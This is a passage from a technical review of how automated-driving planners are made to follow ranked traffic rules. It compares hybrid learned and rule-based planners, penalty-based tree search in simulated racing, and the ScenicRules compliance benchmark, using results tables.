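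The planner first generates a list of candidate trajectories. The rule-based part scores each one under seven ranked STL rules, using the reward that Veer, Leung and colleagues designed to preserve the ranking. It converts these rewards into probabilities and multiplies them by a constant, N_prior, which gives something like a count of imaginary past examples in which drivers chose each candidate. The learned part then estimates how many real training examples from similar scenes support each candidate. The planner adds the two counts and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

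The numbers below are made up, and N_prior is set to 1,000. In both scenes the learned part favours the faster candidate by nine to one, but it has ten times as much evidence in the familiar scene.

| | Stay at the limit | Drive faster |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the rules | 900 | 100 |
| Evidence in a familiar scene | 500 | 4,500 |
| Total in the familiar scene | 1,400 | 4,600 |
| Evidence in an unfamiliar scene | 50 | 450 |
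| Total in the unfamiliar scene | 950 | 550 |

The car speeds in the familiar scene and obeys the limit in the unfamiliar one. This is reasonable if the main danger is that a network behaves erratically outside its training data. It is less suitable if the recordings contain violations, because the planner then relies most on the drivers where the recordings show them speeding most often. A larger N_prior would strengthen the rules, but it would do so in every scene.

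Patrikar and colleagues trained the planner on recordings from one city in the nuPlan dataset and tested it in that city and in another. The two cities, Boston and Singapore, differ in road layout, traffic density and which side of the road people drive on. The test was open-loop with three-second plans, and the other cars followed their recorded paths. Each cell below shows the percentage of plans with a collision, followed by the percentage that left the road.

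| Training city, test city | Learned planner | Rule-based planner | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, Boston | 0.76 / 0.10 | 1.12 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 |
| Boston, Singapore | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.01 |
| Singapore, Singapore | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
| Singapore, Boston | 1.05 / 0.15 | 1.12 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.03 |

The combined planner had the fewest collisions in every row. The abstract's average safety improvement of 38.43% covers only the unfamiliar cities, where the improvement was 58% in Singapore and 19% in Boston. One possible reason for the difference is that the estimate of familiarity worked better when the planner moved from Boston to Singapore than the other way around. The Boston-trained planner's evidence fell to about a third of its home level in Singapore, while the Singapore-trained planner's evidence fell only to about 80% of its home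 level in Boston.

The rule-based planner collided more often than the learned one in Boston, although avoiding collisions was its most important rule. Patrikar and colleagues traced this to the rule-based planner's assumption that other vehicles keep their current velocity. In their example, a car approaches from behind and the planner doesn't move forward fast enough. The replayed car could not brake for the planner, so some of these collisions might not happen in real traffic. The example still suggests that a learned model may predict other drivers better than a simple formula does.

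The seven rules include traffic lights and the speed limit, but the published safety scores cover only collisions and leaving the road, so the test can't show whether the combined planner obeys traffic law better. Patrikar and colleagues leave closed-loop tests for future work.

### Yes-or-no penalties in a racing search

*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used Monte Carlo tree search for a simulated race between two cars. It used neither a learned planner nor a robustness score. A faster car, the attacker, tries to pass the defender ahead of it. One fair-racing rule lets the defender move across to block the attacker only once. Another requires the defender to leave space when a faster attacker tries to pass along the edge of the track.

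Each car chooses between two lateral positions in each of three rounds, and a second program computes the resulting trajectories. The search rewards each car for its own progress and penalises it for the opponent's. If the defender breaks a rule, its reward falls by 15 points, however serious the breach is.

Huang and colleagues ran 50 random starts for each combination of knowledge about the rules. The table gives the results for the one-block rule on a straight track. A positive lead means the attacker finished in front.

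| Who knows the rule | Attacker's average lead | Runs in which the defender broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% |
| Both | 4.27 m | 0% |
| Only the attacker | −2.10 m | 94% |
| Only the defender | −2.10 m | 0% |

(A footnote describes the last column as a share of frames, but it is probably a share of runs, since there were 50 runs and every published rate is a multiple of 1/50.) When the defender was given the rule, it never broke it, and the same was true for the second rule and in corners. The attacker benefited only if it was given the rule too, because it then tried to pass on the other side after the first block.

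The fixed penalty was sufficient partly because breaking the rule gained little. On the straight, the attacker's average lead differed by 6.4 metres between runs in which both planners had the rule and runs in which neither did. A metre of progress is worth about one point, so the gain from a breach was usually well below the penalty. If a second block could save 20 metres, the same search would select a plan that breaks the rule.

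A graded score is easy to define for this rule. Let B mean "the defender is ahead and its lateral distance from the attacker is at most 1.8 metres", which is the width of a car. The rule then forbids two separate blocks:

¬◇(¬B ∧ ◇(B ∧ ◇(¬B ∧ ◇B)))

Suppose the defender stays well ahead, and the lateral distances at four successive moments are 2.5, 0.5, 2.2 and 1.9 metres. The defender blocks once, moves away and comes back to within 10 cm of a second block, so the robustness is 0.1. The yes-or-no flag would be the same whether the last distance were 1.7 metres or zero, but the robustness would be −0.1 at 1.7 metres and −0.4 at zero, with the defender directly in front. It can't fall below −0.4 because the margin at the third moment is 0.4 metres.

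The graded score would help a search that has found only violations, since it shows which is closest to complying. It would have added little here, because two cars choosing between two options in each of three rounds have only 64 possible sequences, and the search can try them all. In a race, the graded score could even be a disadvantage, because a defender that earns points for extra distance may leave more room than the rule requires and lose its position. Keeping only the negative part of the robustness, as Halder and colleagues do, would avoid this.

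### How benchmarks measure compliance

The studies above measure compliance in different ways, each with its own rules. The *ScenicRules* benchmark by Chang and colleagues offers a common standard, with 19 ranked rules and 227 types of scene. Of the scene types, 200 cover everyday traffic and 27 come from reports of collisions involving automated vehicles in California.

Chang and colleagues checked the ranking against a dataset in which people had compared pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. Their rulebook ranked the majority's preferred trajectory higher in 80.9% of pairs. The median annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so the rulebook is close to the best that a single ranking could achieve. Reordering the rules for each scene raised agreement to about 86%, but the researchers measured this on the same comparisons they had used to reorder the rules.

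Some disagreements between the rulebook and people concern responsibility. In one scene, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The rulebook ranks swerving to increase clearance above holding course, but most people prefer the car to hold its course because the pedestrians are responsible for the small clearance. A robustness value based on distance does not reflect who is responsible.

The exact wording of a rule also affects the results. By default, the car's whole outline must be on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre to be there, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points.

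In the MetaDrive simulator, they then tested a rule-based controller that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For each type of scene, a search program chose 30 variations that were likely to cause violations. The error score adds up the broken rules, giving more weight to those of higher priority, and ranges from 0 (none broken) to 1 (all broken).

| Scenes | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, learned | Average error, rule-based | Average error, learned |
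|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Everyday, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The rule-based controller did better in everyday scenes, while the learned policy did better in near-accidents. The high violation rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving, because the search program looked for failures and the 19 rules include minor ones such as passenger comfort. The rates also don't measure the performance of imitation learning, since neither the controller nor the policy learned from human drivers.

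The error score also ignores the size of each violation. A planner that reduces its excess speed from 30 km/h to 3 km/h gets the same score. The benchmark does compute the size separately for each rule, and a test of robustness guidance should also report those values. Such a test would also need more responsive traffic, because in the sample scene that Chang and colleagues print, the other car drives along its lane at a set speed without reacting.

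### The missing road test of robustness-guided tree search

None of the road studies discussed here adds a robustness term to a Monte Carlo tree search over an imitation policy, as Aloor and colleagues did for aircraft. Zhong and colleagues and Meng and Fan use robustness to steer a learned model but don't build a tree. Huang and colleagues build a tree but use neither a learned model nor a graded score. All of these tests used simulations or recorded traffic rather than a car driving on a public road.

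A direct test would have to include a comparison with guided diffusion, which already reduces violations sharply in simulation. Tree search might do better when a rule requires several steps in order, because it can compare different sequences of manoeuvres, while a gradient only improves the trajectory it starts from. The poor results from selecting among unguided samples suggest that tree search could also do worse if its options don't include manoeuvres that human drivers rarely choose.
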